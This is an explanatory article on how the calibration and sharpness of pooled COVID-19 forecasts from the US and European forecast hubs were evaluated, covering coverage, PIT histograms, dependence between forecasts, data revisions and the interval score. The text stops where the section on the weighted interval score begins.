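# Calibration and sharpness of pooled COVID-19 forecasts

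## What were pooled COVID-19 forecasts, and what did their intervals promise?

Pooled COVID-19 forecasts were weekly predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, made by combining the forecasts of many teams. Each gave a central estimate and a set of ranges around it, each with a stated probability of containing the number that health authorities would later report. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published such forecasts from April 2020, and similar projects followed in Europe. Teams had to submit their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, so statisticians could later compare the stated probabilities with what happened. They wanted the ranges to contain the outcome as often as stated and to be narrow enough to be useful.

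In its weekly report of July 2021, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021), the American project behind the CDC's figures, pooled the forecasts of 40 models. Its central estimate was between 1,600 and 1,700 deaths nationwide in each of the next four weeks. For the last of those weeks, ending August 7, its 95% prediction intervals were 760 to 3,915 deaths and 54,256 to 382,752 reported cases. According to the pooled forecast, each count had a 95% chance of falling within its interval, a 2.5% chance of falling below it and a 2.5% chance of falling above it.

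The Delta variant was spreading fast that July. By early August the country was reporting roughly 100,000 new cases a day, or about 700,000 a week, far above the top of the case interval. One miss doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong, since a well-calibrated 95% interval should miss one time in twenty. Judging the probabilities requires counting misses across a large archive of forecasts in one format.

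### How a forecast hub worked

A forecast hub is a central archive of forecasts with fixed rules about what to predict and how to record it. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) traces the design to climate modelling, from which epidemiologists had already borrowed it for dengue and influenza. In early April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the same design.

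For the first month the hub's staff downloaded forecasts that teams had posted online and converted them by hand. From May 2020 the teams had to format and submit their own. The archive began with fewer than ten models a week. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The models came from university groups, companies, government laboratories and private individuals. Some simulated transmission from person to person, while others extrapolated recent counts by statistics or machine learning. The hub set no conditions on data or code and rejected a file only if it broke the formatting rules.

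Teams submitted forecasts each week, on Sunday or before a deadline on Monday. Automated checks confirmed that each file was at most two days old, had consistent dates and used only the permitted probability levels. The hub pooled the accepted forecasts on Monday evening or Tuesday morning, and the CDC usually posted the result on Wednesday. Every submission had a public time stamp, so nobody could improve a forecast unnoticed after the event.

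Weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday. A team that filed between October 6 and October 12, 2020 forecast the deaths reported from October 11 to October 17 as "one week ahead" and those reported in the following seven days as "two weeks ahead". Teams could forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead and cases up to 8, but the pooled forecast stopped at four weeks because the hub had no good evidence that the models were accurate beyond that. The target was always the reported number, which for cases and deaths was the count kept by Johns Hopkins University, including its later revisions and the occasional backlog that a state released in a single week.

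Teams described their uncertainty with predictive quantiles. Each quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling at or below, according to the forecast. In the July 2021 forecast, the 97.5% quantile was 3,915 deaths, so the pooled forecast gave a 97.5% chance that the count would be at or below that number. For deaths and hospital admissions, teams could submit 23 quantiles: 1%, 2.5%, every fifth percentage point from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. For cases, the hub accepted only seven (2.5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 97.5%) to keep the volume of data manageable, because case forecasts covered more than 3,000 counties.

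This format is compact and easy to score, but it gives no information about the extremes beyond the 1% and 99% quantiles. It also doesn't show how one week's outcome relates to the next, so a reader who sees four weekly intervals for a state cannot work out the chance of four bad weeks in a row.

To enter the pool, a model needed a full set of quantiles at every horizon. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub says that, for total deaths, it also excluded models that put more than a 10% chance on the cumulative count going down, or that projected more deaths than the place had inhabitants. Until July 2020 the hub averaged the models' values at each quantile level, and from then on it took their median. This change considerably affects the width of the intervals.

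The public saw a condensed version of the pooled forecasts. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021), a page from that January, drew on 39 modelling groups and led with a range of 16,200 to 29,600 new deaths likely in the week ending February 6. News reports could sound more precise. Bloomberg News' *Covid Increase in Hot-Spot U.S. States Is Forecast to Worsen* (2021) gave the pooled forecast for the week ending August 14 as 306,909 cases nationally and 62,744 in Florida, although the hub's own intervals for these figures were very wide.

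The US hub's software and file format spread quickly. Modellers set up a hub for Germany and Poland and ran a pre-registered study of short-term forecasts there during the second wave. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in March 2021 with funding from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. It collected forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries one to four weeks ahead, which made 256 targets every week.

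Teams in the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, projected the epidemic over much longer periods than the forecasts covered, under stated assumptions about things such as vaccination rates. Strictly speaking, a forecast is unconditional, so anyone can compare it directly with the observed number, whereas a scenario projection can be tested this way only if its assumptions come true. The distinction is less clear in practice. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, note that the US forecast hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but most individual models built in assumptions about future policy and behaviour.

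The US hub had already dropped its case and death forecasts when it stopped taking submissions on May 1, 2024. In April 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) still gave pooled forecasts with prediction intervals for hospital admissions and emergency department visits.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A central prediction interval lies between two quantiles that leave out equal probability on each side. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile, and the 50% interval from the 25% to the 75% quantile. The 23 quantiles for deaths therefore give a median and 11 intervals, from a 10% interval to a 98% one. The seven quantiles for cases give a median and three intervals, at 50%, 80% and 95%.

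"Central" refers to probability, so the median need not be in the middle of the range. In the July 2021 forecast, the interval for deaths extended from about 900 below the median to more than 2,200 above it. This asymmetry makes sense for an epidemic, because counts cannot fall below zero but can multiply.

Nominal coverage is the share of outcomes that the intervals should contain if their stated probabilities are right, and empirical coverage is the share they did contain. For example, if there are 95% intervals for deaths in each of the 50 states in one week, nominal coverage is 95%, so 47 or 48 of the intervals should contain the outcome. If only 40 do, empirical coverage is 80%. Forecasters are overconfident if their intervals contain the outcome less often than stated, and underconfident if they contain it more often. Underconfident forecasts also misstate the odds, as when 50% intervals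 contain 80% of outcomes.

Calibration is broader than coverage. It means that the forecast probabilities agree statistically with what then happened, at every probability level and on each side of the forecast. For example, Ray, Wattanachit and colleagues write in *Ensemble Forecasts of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the U.S.* that only 1% of outcomes should exceed the 99% quantile. Intervals can reach their nominal coverage and still be badly calibrated. If 95% intervals miss exactly 5% of the time, but every miss is on the high side, anyone who prepares for the upper end will be underprepared twice as often as the forecast implies.

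Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of the outcome. An interval of 120 to 200 deaths is sharper than one of 50 to 400 for the same state and week. Sharpness is harder to compare across different targets, as the hub's national intervals show. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2020) forecast 6,900 to 7,500 deaths a week over the coming month. Its 95% interval for the last week of that month appears below beside three from July 2021, all made about four weeks ahead.

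| Forecast made | What it predicted (United States) | 95% interval | Width | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Deaths, week ending August 22, 2020 | 4,661–11,198 | 6,537 | 2.4 |
| July 2021 | Deaths, week ending August 7, 2021 | 760–3,915 | 3,155 | 5.2 |
| July 2021 | Hospital admissions on August 9, 2021 | 2,081–10,780 | 8,699 | 5.2 |
| July 2021 | Cases, week ending August 7, 2021 | 54,256–382,752 | 328,496 | 7.1 |

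The 2021 interval is about half as wide as the 2020 one in number of deaths, but far wider relative to the number of deaths expected. The case interval spans a sevenfold range, from a declining epidemic to a serious wave, and the actual number of cases still fell outside it.

### The baseline model

To judge whether forecast intervals were too wide, the hub compared them with those of a baseline model it built in May 2020. This deliberately simple model predicts no change from the latest week and bases its uncertainty on past weekly changes. If a state reported 200 deaths last week, the baseline's median for each of the next four weeks is 200. If the state's count has usually changed by no more than 60 from one week to the next, the one-week interval will extend about 60 either side of 200. The model does not account for variants, vaccines or infection.

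The baseline is harder to beat than it looks. When an epidemic is steady, "the same as last week" is a good forecast, and intervals drawn from real past changes have a reasonable width. The baseline does badly when counts are climbing or falling steeply, because its centre stays at last week's count. A pooled forecast that cannot beat it gives a health department no information beyond that count. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who ran the US hub and the forecasting centres allied with it, used the comparison for this purpose, pointing out that a forecaster can trivially reach proper coverage with enormous intervals.

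### Why a planner needs both

An interval of zero to a million deaths a week will always contain the true count, but it is too wide to help a hospital decide how many ventilators to order. An interval that is too narrow does more harm, because it makes the forecast seem more certain than it is. Suppose a hospital network staffs for the 97.5% quantile of admissions. If the forecasts are calibrated, it should run short in about one week in forty, a risk it can weigh against the cost of idle beds. If the 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, with misses split evenly above and below, it will run short in one week in ten, with no warning that the risk was four times what the forecasts stated. Ray and colleagues similarly describe the damage from extreme errors as unexpected shortages or oversupply.

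The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery wrote in 2007 that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which is now the standard statement of how the two properties fit together. A forecast must first be calibrated, and calibrated forecasts are then compared on sharpness. Suppose two forecasters' 95% intervals for the same state each contain the outcome in 95 weeks out of 100, but one forecaster's intervals are about 350 deaths wide and the other's about 80. Both are calibrated, but the narrower intervals are more informative about the epidemic. Narrowing them further would improve the forecast only if they still contained the outcome 95% of the time.

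Gneiting later worked on the US hub's evaluation of its death forecasts. His principle of preferring the sharpest calibrated forecast was hard to apply there, because real forecasts are seldom exactly calibrated. One model's 95% intervals may contain 90% of outcomes at a width of 100 deaths while another's contain 94% at a width of 160, and the principle doesn't rank them because neither is calibrated. Choosing between them means deciding how much extra width to accept to avoid a miss. The hubs did this with the weighted interval score, a single number that adds the width of the intervals to penalties for outcomes that fall outside them.

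## How can one check that intervals cover as often as they claim?

The check is a count. Suppose an evaluator has $n$ forecasts, each with an interval at the same nominal level. The interval of forecast $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and the health authorities later report the number $y_i$. Then

$$\text{empirical coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of intervals that contained the outcome. The US hub's July 2021 interval for national cases missed the outcome, so it adds 0.

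Before checking coverage, the evaluator has to decide which forecasts to include. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) used forecasts made one to four weeks ahead between July 28, 2020 and December 21, 2021. They included a team only if it supplied every required quantile and forecast at least 50 states and territories (or three-quarters of the counties) in at least half of the weeks. About 9.7 million of the 15 million forecasts in the archive met these criteria.

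At each interval level the format allows, the evaluator calculates the share of intervals that contained the outcome. The evaluator then plots this empirical coverage on the vertical axis against nominal coverage on the horizontal. Calibrated forecasts give points near the diagonal, and overconfident forecasts give points below it. Death forecasts yield 11 points and case forecasts three. These points aren't independent evidence because the intervals are nested, so an outcome inside the 50% interval is also inside the 95% interval.

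Several levels are still worth plotting, because a forecast's narrow intervals can cover about as often as they claim while its wide ones don't. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, a study of English hospital trusts, tested a simple average of three models. Two weeks ahead, its 50% intervals contained 46% of outcomes, but its 90% intervals contained only 76%. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reports a milder case for a single model of US COVID-19, tested at 11 levels. Its intervals up to 70% contained slightly too many outcomes, and those from 80% upwards slightly too few.

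### Which side the misses fall on

Interval coverage ignores the direction of a miss. One-sided coverage records it, by counting how many outcomes fell at or below each quantile:

$$c_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{y_i \le q_{i,\tau}\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the quantile level, such as 0.975, and $q_{i,\tau}$ is forecast $i$'s value for that quantile. For a calibrated forecaster, the one-sided coverage $c_\tau$ is close to $\tau$. The coverage of a central interval is the one-sided coverage at its upper end minus that at its lower end, plus the share of outcomes that land exactly on the lower end.

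The four forecasters below are invented. Three of them have 95% intervals that contain 80% of outcomes, so an evaluator who looked only at interval coverage could not tell those three apart.

| Forecaster's fault | Outcomes at or below the 2.5% quantile | At or below the median | At or below the 97.5% quantile | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 50% | 97.5% | 95% |
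| Intervals too narrow | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Intervals too low | 0.5% | 30% | 80.5% | 80% |
| Intervals too high | 19.5% | 70% | 99.5% | 80% |

A forecaster should widen intervals that are too narrow and move up intervals that sit too low. Widening the low intervals would also raise coverage, but it would add width at the bottom, where hardly any outcomes fall.

Some evaluators summarize the plot as one number. *Parity Calibration* (Chung, Rumack and Gupta, 2023) computes one-sided coverage at 100 evenly spaced levels and averages the absolute gaps between $c_\tau$ and $\tau$. This average is useful for ranking many models, but it drops the sign of each gap. For example, the "too low" and "too high" forecasters both have an average gap of 13 points over the three levels in the table.

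Coverage is also harder to check for small places, because many outcomes land exactly on a quantile. Suppose a small state reports no deaths in 30 weeks out of 100, and a model's 10% quantile for that state is zero every week. Then 30% of outcomes are at or below the quantile and none are strictly below it. In *Model diagnostics and forecast evaluation for quantiles* (2023), a version of which is a chapter of Wolffram's doctoral thesis, *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time* (2025), Gneiting and ten co-authors calculate both shares and see a conflict with calibration only if the nominal level lies outside the range between them. In the example, 10% lies between 0% and 30%, so the quantile passes. In the US hub's data, the two shares were far apart for Vermont's weekly deaths. A pooled forecast from a group in Karlsruhe agreed well with calibration there when the evaluators used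 both shares, but would have looked unreliable if they had used only one. For national deaths, ties hardly ever occurred.

### The probability integral transform

A forecast that gives a full probability distribution allows a finer check. The evaluator calculates the probability that the forecast gave to the observed number or anything lower. If a state reports 200 deaths and the forecast gave an 80% chance of 200 or fewer, this value is 0.8. Statisticians call it the probability integral transform (PIT) and write it as $F_i(y_i)$, where $F_i$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and $y_i$ is the observed number.

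The PIT values of many calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of them is flat. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, explain that a bell shape means underconfidence, since too many outcomes fell in the middle of the distributions. A U shape means overconfidence. A histogram that rises to the right means the forecasts were too low, because too many outcomes fell in their upper halves.

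Hub forecasts contain no full distribution, so an evaluator cannot calculate the PIT exactly without guessing at the shape between the quantiles. The evaluator can instead use the quantiles to divide the range into bins and count the outcomes in each. The seven quantiles for cases make eight bins, and out of 1,000 calibrated forecasts the expected numbers of outcomes in them are 25, 75, 150, 250, 250, 150, 75 and 25. Each bar in the histogram is the observed number divided by the expected one, so a calibrated forecaster has bars of height 1. If 100 outcomes fall in each of the two end bins, the end bars have height 4 and the 95% intervals contain 80% of outcomes.

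The 23 quantiles for deaths make 24 bins, with a 1% bin at each end. These show the tails in more detail but require a large archive, since 100 forecasts should put only one outcome in each end bin. The histogram doesn't show how far outside the last quantile an outcome fell in either format, so a count just above the highest quantile lands in the same bin as one ten times as high.

A flat PIT histogram is necessary for good forecasts but far from sufficient. Rumack and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who ignores all current information and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes. This forecaster's histogram is flat, even though the forecasts are the same every week.

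### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose a forecaster's 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in nine weeks out of ten and 45% in the tenth. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, the same as if the intervals were slightly too narrow every week. The overall figure doesn't show that the intervals missed more than half of outcomes in one week, which is when people most need them if that week is the start of a wave.

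Failures can also cancel out completely. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, describe a hypothetical forecaster who issues three kinds of forecast equally often, each dividing the probability among a low, a middle and a high range.

| Forecast (low / middle / high) | True probabilities | Coverage of the 50% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 50% / 10% / 40% | 35% |
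| 25% / 50% / 25% | 10% / 80% / 10% | 80% |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 40% / 10% / 50% | 35% |

The last column follows from the other two. It averages exactly 50%, and the PIT histogram for all three kinds of forecast together is flat, even though each kind is wrong.

Conditional coverage is the stricter requirement that rules out such cases. The intervals must reach their nominal level given what the forecaster knew, and not only on average:

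$$P(l \le Y \le u \mid \text{information at the time of the forecast}) = 1-\alpha,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal coverage. Nobody can test this for every possible piece of information, so evaluators sort the forecasts into groups and calculate coverage in each.

Forecasts are easiest to sort by horizon. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions, occupancy and deaths* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) gives separate coverage rates for the 50% and 90% intervals in England at horizons from 1 to 21 days. When horizons are combined, good coverage one week ahead can mask poor coverage at four weeks.

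Sorting coverage by place matters because most forecasts are for small places. Of the 9.7 million case forecasts that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, about 9.4 million were for counties, 280,000 for states and territories, and 5,000 for the nation. A single coverage rate would mostly reflect counties, many of which reported few or no cases. The evaluation therefore reports the three levels separately, splits the counties into five groups by population, and bases most of its analysis on the 628 largest.

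Sorting forecasts by epidemic phase reveals a fault that one-sided coverage misses. Rumack and colleagues observe that some flu forecasters predict too little change from week to week. These forecasters' PIT values are too high while the epidemic grows, because incidence exceeds the forecast, and too low after the peak. Combined, the two phases produce a U-shaped histogram, which normally means that the intervals are too narrow. According to Lopez and colleagues, most teams that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States also predicted too few cases during growth and too many during decline. Wider intervals would have improved their coverage, but so would a better estimate of the trend, and the pooled histogram can't distinguish narrow intervals from a poorly estimated trend.

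Forecasts can also be sorted by their own values. Take all the weeks in which a model's 75% quantile was near 5,000 deaths. In about three-quarters of those weeks the count should have been 5,000 or lower. The quantile reliability diagram makes this comparison over the whole range of forecasts. The forecast quantile is on the horizontal axis, and on the vertical axis is the number that was in fact the 75% quantile of outcomes when the model issued such a forecast. Points on the diagonal mean calibration. If the curve climbs above the diagonal at the right-hand end, the model's quantile was too low whenever it forecast many deaths. (Chung and colleagues use the name "reliability diagram" for the simpler plot of one-sided coverage against nominal level, so it pays to check the axes.)

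To draw the curve, the evaluator groups similar forecasts. Early versions used bins, but the choice of bin boundaries can change the curve. Wolffram recommends a method that Gneiting and Resin developed for quantiles and other summaries, which uses the data to determine the groups. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever the estimates fall from one forecast to the next, it merges the neighbours and replaces their estimates with the 75% quantile of the merged outcomes, repeating this until the curve never falls. The method assumes only that higher forecasts should go with outcomes at least as high as those for lower forecasts.

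Wolffram shows these diagrams for one-week-ahead forecasts of national deaths at the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, using the hub's baseline, its pooled forecast and the Karlsruhe forecast. All nine curves scatter around the diagonal, and tests for conditional miscalibration gave p-values between 0.20 and 0.61. This is only mildly reassuring, because a few dozen national forecasts can reveal gross miscalibration but not moderate miscalibration, and these three quantiles are far from the tails.

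### Turning points picked out afterwards

Forecasters know the place, horizon and value of a forecast on the day they make it, but not whether the epidemic is about to turn. Sorting forecasts by what happened later can reward the wrong forecaster, a problem that Sebastian Lerch, Gneiting and two colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

Checking coverage only in the weeks when cases jumped can make a poorly calibrated forecaster look better than a well-calibrated one. Suppose cases jump in ten of 100 weeks. Forecaster A's 95% intervals contain 95 of the 100 outcomes, and all five misses come in jump weeks. Forecaster B predicts a jump every week, and its intervals contain the outcome in nine of the ten jump weeks and in no others, so its overall coverage is 9%. An evaluator who checks only the jump weeks, because they seem to matter most, will find 90% coverage for B and 50% for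 A.

A's 50% coverage isn't a sign of miscalibration, either. Calibrated 95% intervals miss 5% of the time, and the misses are concentrated in the weeks with the most surprising outcomes. Coverage in weeks chosen for being surprising will therefore be low even for perfect forecasts.

This affects how to read the results by phase for US cases. Lopez and colleagues defined the phases with estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. A state was in an increasing phase when this number was at least 90% likely to be above 1, and in a decreasing phase when it was at least 90% likely to be below 1. Peaks were the weeks between an increase and a decrease. Nobody can identify a peak by this definition until the decline has begun, so coverage at peaks is low partly because the peaks were identified in hindsight. Growth phases, however, usually last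 for weeks, and forecasters could see the counts rising. The evaluation found that 95% intervals contained fewer than half the outcomes during the growth phases of three separate waves, and selecting phases in hindsight is at most a small part of the reason.

One safeguard is to count false alarms as well as hits. Lopez and colleagues classed a forecast as predicting an increase if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count, and found that such forecasts were most common at the peaks, when cases were about to stop rising. Another is to avoid using hindsight to select weeks for the main evaluation. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* scores all weeks before discussing the inflection points separately.

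### How many independent forecasts are there?

An empirical coverage rate is an estimate and has a sampling error. If the forecasts are independent and the true coverage is $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.2 percentage points for 14,260 forecasts, so an observed rate of 91% would be overwhelming evidence of overconfidence. For 100 forecasts, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so 91% is less than two standard errors below 95% and could well be due to chance.

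Coverage rates from very short records are hardly informative. The German and Polish evaluations of early 2021 covered 12 weeks, so the 95% intervals for one country and horizon could contain 12 outcomes (100%), 11 (92%), 10 (83%) or fewer. Even if the intervals were calibrated and the weeks independent, there would be a 12% chance of coverage of 83% or lower. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes two flu models as somewhat conservative because their 80% intervals contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes in one season. If a season supplies 30 independent forecasts, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the first model's result could easily be chance, while the second's is very unlikely to be.

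The US archive is large, but its forecasts are far from independent, for three reasons.

Forecasts for different states tend to miss together, because a new variant reaches most states within weeks and a holiday delays reporting everywhere at once. When the CDC posted its last pooled case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron took over, observed cases in most places fell outside the 95% intervals at every horizon. These count as a couple of hundred misses, but they were essentially one error. Lopez and colleagues also found that neighbouring states tended to have similar forecast accuracy relative to the baseline, with a spatial correlation statistic of 0.36 for the pooled forecast. This is only indirect evidence that states miss together, because it measures accuracy over the whole period rather than simultaneous misses.

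The hub made four forecasts of each week's deaths, from one, two, three and four weeks before. If the count jumps unexpectedly, all four are likely to miss.

Four-week-ahead forecasts made on consecutive Mondays also share three future weeks, so whatever throws off the first will probably throw off the second, even when the forecasts are ideal.

By a standard formula from survey sampling, if forecasts come in groups of $m$ and the hits within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts carry as much information about coverage as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, forecasts for 50 states over 70 weeks make 3,500 in total. If hits in the same week have a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 15.7, so the 3,500 forecasts carry as much information as about 223 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.4 to 1.5 points, without yet accounting for the overlap between weeks.

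Tests for this situation come mostly from finance, where banks must show that their losses exceed a stated limit as rarely as they claim. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) separates tests of unconditional coverage, which check whether the overall frequency of misses is right, from tests of conditional coverage, which also check whether misses tend to follow one another. If they do, the observed miss rate varies more than a test that assumes independence allows for, and such a test may reject forecasts whose long-run miss rate is correct.

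In 1998 the economist Peter Christoffersen proposed a widely used test of whether intervals have the right coverage and whether their misses are independent. The evaluator writes a 1 for every hit and a 0 for every miss. For good 95% intervals, the sequence should look like independent draws with a 95% chance of a 1, so a miss should be no more likely after a miss than after a hit. The test would catch a forecaster whose ten misses in 200 weeks all came in a row, even though the coverage is exactly 95%.

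Christoffersen's test suits a single series of one-step-ahead forecasts, but hub data usually cover several horizons and many places. Forecasts for more than one week ahead have overlapping horizons, so even an ideal forecaster's hits are dependent. Testing many places also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities* (2018) applies the test to 90 series and considers the usual correction, which divides a 1% risk of a false alarm among them. Each series is then tested at a level of about 0.0001, at which the test rejects nothing. For the related task of comparing two forecasters' average scores, Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test has no widely accepted extension to several places, and that several horizons raise similar difficulties.

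Evaluations of the hubs have mostly used simpler tools. Wolffram draws bands around the diagonal of the coverage plot to show how far a calibrated forecaster's coverage would stray by chance. The bands come from the binomial distribution, which assumes independence. That assumption is reasonable for one-week-ahead forecasts in one place, but it would make the bands far too narrow for all states together. A cruder but safer method is to resample the archive in blocks of several consecutive weeks, keeping every state and horizon in a block together, and measure how much the coverage rate varies across the resampled archives. This spread reflects any correlation within blocks. It will still be unreliable if the archive contains only three or four waves, because resampling cannot add new ones.

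### What counts as the outcome

Coverage also depends on which numbers the evaluator treats as the truth, because states kept revising their figures long after the first report. Lopez and colleagues compared the case counts first reported with those in a file from April 2, 2022. In 17% of the weeks they examined across the states, at least one day's count had changed, and 43 of 51 jurisdictions had made such revisions.

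Data revisions can change whether an interval counts as covering the outcome. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Ohio. On February 15, 2021, the state's data contained a huge spike of newly reported deaths. A week later, the provider had spread those deaths over earlier weeks. A forecast made before the spike would probably count as a miss against the first version of the data but might be a hit against the second. A model that took the spike at face value on February 15 and projected thousands more deaths would miss badly against the revised figures, even though it had read the available data sensibly. Different models' forecasts for Ohio that day differed by orders of magnitude.

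Scoring forecasts against the data as first reported tests whether forecasters can predict what authorities will announce, including backlogs, while scoring against revised data is closer to testing whether they can predict the epidemic. Whichever version is used for scoring, anyone who rebuilds a past forecast, or trains a pooling method on past accuracy, has to use the data as they stood on the forecast date. Ray and colleagues warn that a pooled forecast trained on revised figures can have a large advantage that it would not have had in real time.

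Anomalies in the case data affect measured coverage more at high nominal levels. Lopez and colleagues flagged days whose case counts at least two of three algorithms identified as implausible, which affected about 3% of weeks. If every one of those weeks fell outside an otherwise calibrated 95% interval, coverage would drop to about 92%. They also found negative weekly counts in Missouri and the Virgin Islands, which no forecast could have contained because the hub didn't accept negative predictions. They excluded those two weeks and one from Florida. Leaving out the revised weeks, and then the anomalous ones, made no real difference to their comparisons of accuracy across phases. But those comparisons used the weighted interval score, so they don't show how much the coverage rates would have changed.

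Missing forecasts can distort a comparison of models more than bad data can. Scores can be adjusted for them, as in the German and Polish study, which gave a team that skipped a week the worst score of any model for that week. A coverage rate, however, normally includes only the forecasts a team submitted. In the US case evaluation, the model with the best coverage was LNQ-ens1, the only one whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes for the nation, for states and for large counties. Its forecasts cover only about two-thirds of the period and stop in June 2021, so its coverage rate leaves out the Delta and Omicron waves. To compare it fairly with the pooled forecast, an evaluator would have to calculate both coverage rates using only the weeks and places that LNQ-ens1 forecast.

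## How is sharpness measured and weighed against calibration?

The simplest measure of sharpness is the width of an interval, $u-l$, which can be calculated before the outcome is known. Width can distinguish a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes from a better-informed one, even when both have flat PIT histograms. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated such a "climatological" forecaster and an ideal one. Each round of the simulation draws $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts the second distribution, while the climatological forecaster always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are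 about 3.3 units wide, and the climatological forecaster's are about 4.7.

### Width and the size of the place

A hub forecast contains several intervals, so it has several widths. In England, Manley and colleagues combined the widths of the 50% and 90% intervals into one number for each forecast:

$$\text{sharpness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,(u_{k,i}-l_{k,i}).$$

$N$ is the number of days in the forecast, and $\alpha_k$ is the probability that interval $k$ leaves out, which is 0.5 for the 50% interval and 0.1 for the 90% interval. Each day therefore contributes a quarter of the 50% interval's width plus a twentieth of the 90% interval's width. If the 50% interval for a day's admissions is 900 to 1,100 and the 90% interval is 750 to 1,300, that day contributes 50 + 27.5 = 77.5. In that study, the models that were consistently sharpest for hospital admissions also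 had the lowest coverage, and the pooled projection was among the least sharp.

This works for one country, but interval widths from a large and a small state are not comparable. Suppose the 95% interval for weekly deaths is 800 to 1,250 in a large state and 4 to 18 in a small one. The large state's interval is 32 times as wide, but its upper end is only 1.6 times its lower end, while the small state's upper end is 4.5 times its lower end. An average of raw widths over all states would mostly reflect the few largest states.

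Small counts are noisier in relative terms, so dividing the upper end of each interval by the lower end doesn't make comparisons between large and small states fair either. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, the standard deviation is 32% of the mean at 10 expected deaths and 3% at 1,000. Even an ideal forecaster would need relatively wider intervals for the small state. The safest comparison is between forecasters for the same place and week.

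### The interval score

To weigh width against misses, the hubs started from the interval score, which statisticians had used for decades. For a central interval that leaves out probability $\alpha$, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

The interval score is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome $y$ falls outside it, a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. Lower scores are better. The multiplier $2/\alpha$ is 40 for a 95% interval ($\alpha = 0.05$) and 4 for a 50% interval ($\alpha = 0.5$).

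A narrow 95% interval might run from 80 to 120 deaths and a wide one from 60 to 160. If 110 people die, both contain the outcome, and their scores are their widths, 40 and 100. If 130 die, the narrow interval misses by 10 and scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440, while the wide one still scores 100.

Suppose the forecasters issue these intervals every week, the wide interval always contains the outcome, and the narrow one misses a share $p$ of the time, always by 10 deaths. The narrow interval's average score is $40 + 400p$, which is below 100 as long as $p$ is below 15%. A forecaster whose 95% intervals contain only 90% of outcomes would average 80 and beat one whose intervals contain all of them. If the misses were by 30 deaths, the narrow interval would score better on average only if it missed less than 5% of the time. The interval score therefore depends on the size of the misses as well as their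 frequency, while coverage depends only on their frequency.

The multiplier $2/\alpha$ is the only one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they submit the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper end of a 95% interval by one death always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 40 when the outcome is above the interval. The change therefore lowers the expected score if outcomes land above the interval more than one time in 40, or 2.5% of the time. The expected score is lowest when the upper end is the 97.5% quantile, and the same reasoning puts the lower end at the 2.5% quantile.

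### The weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the interval scores at all $K$ levels with the distance between the outcome and the median $m$:

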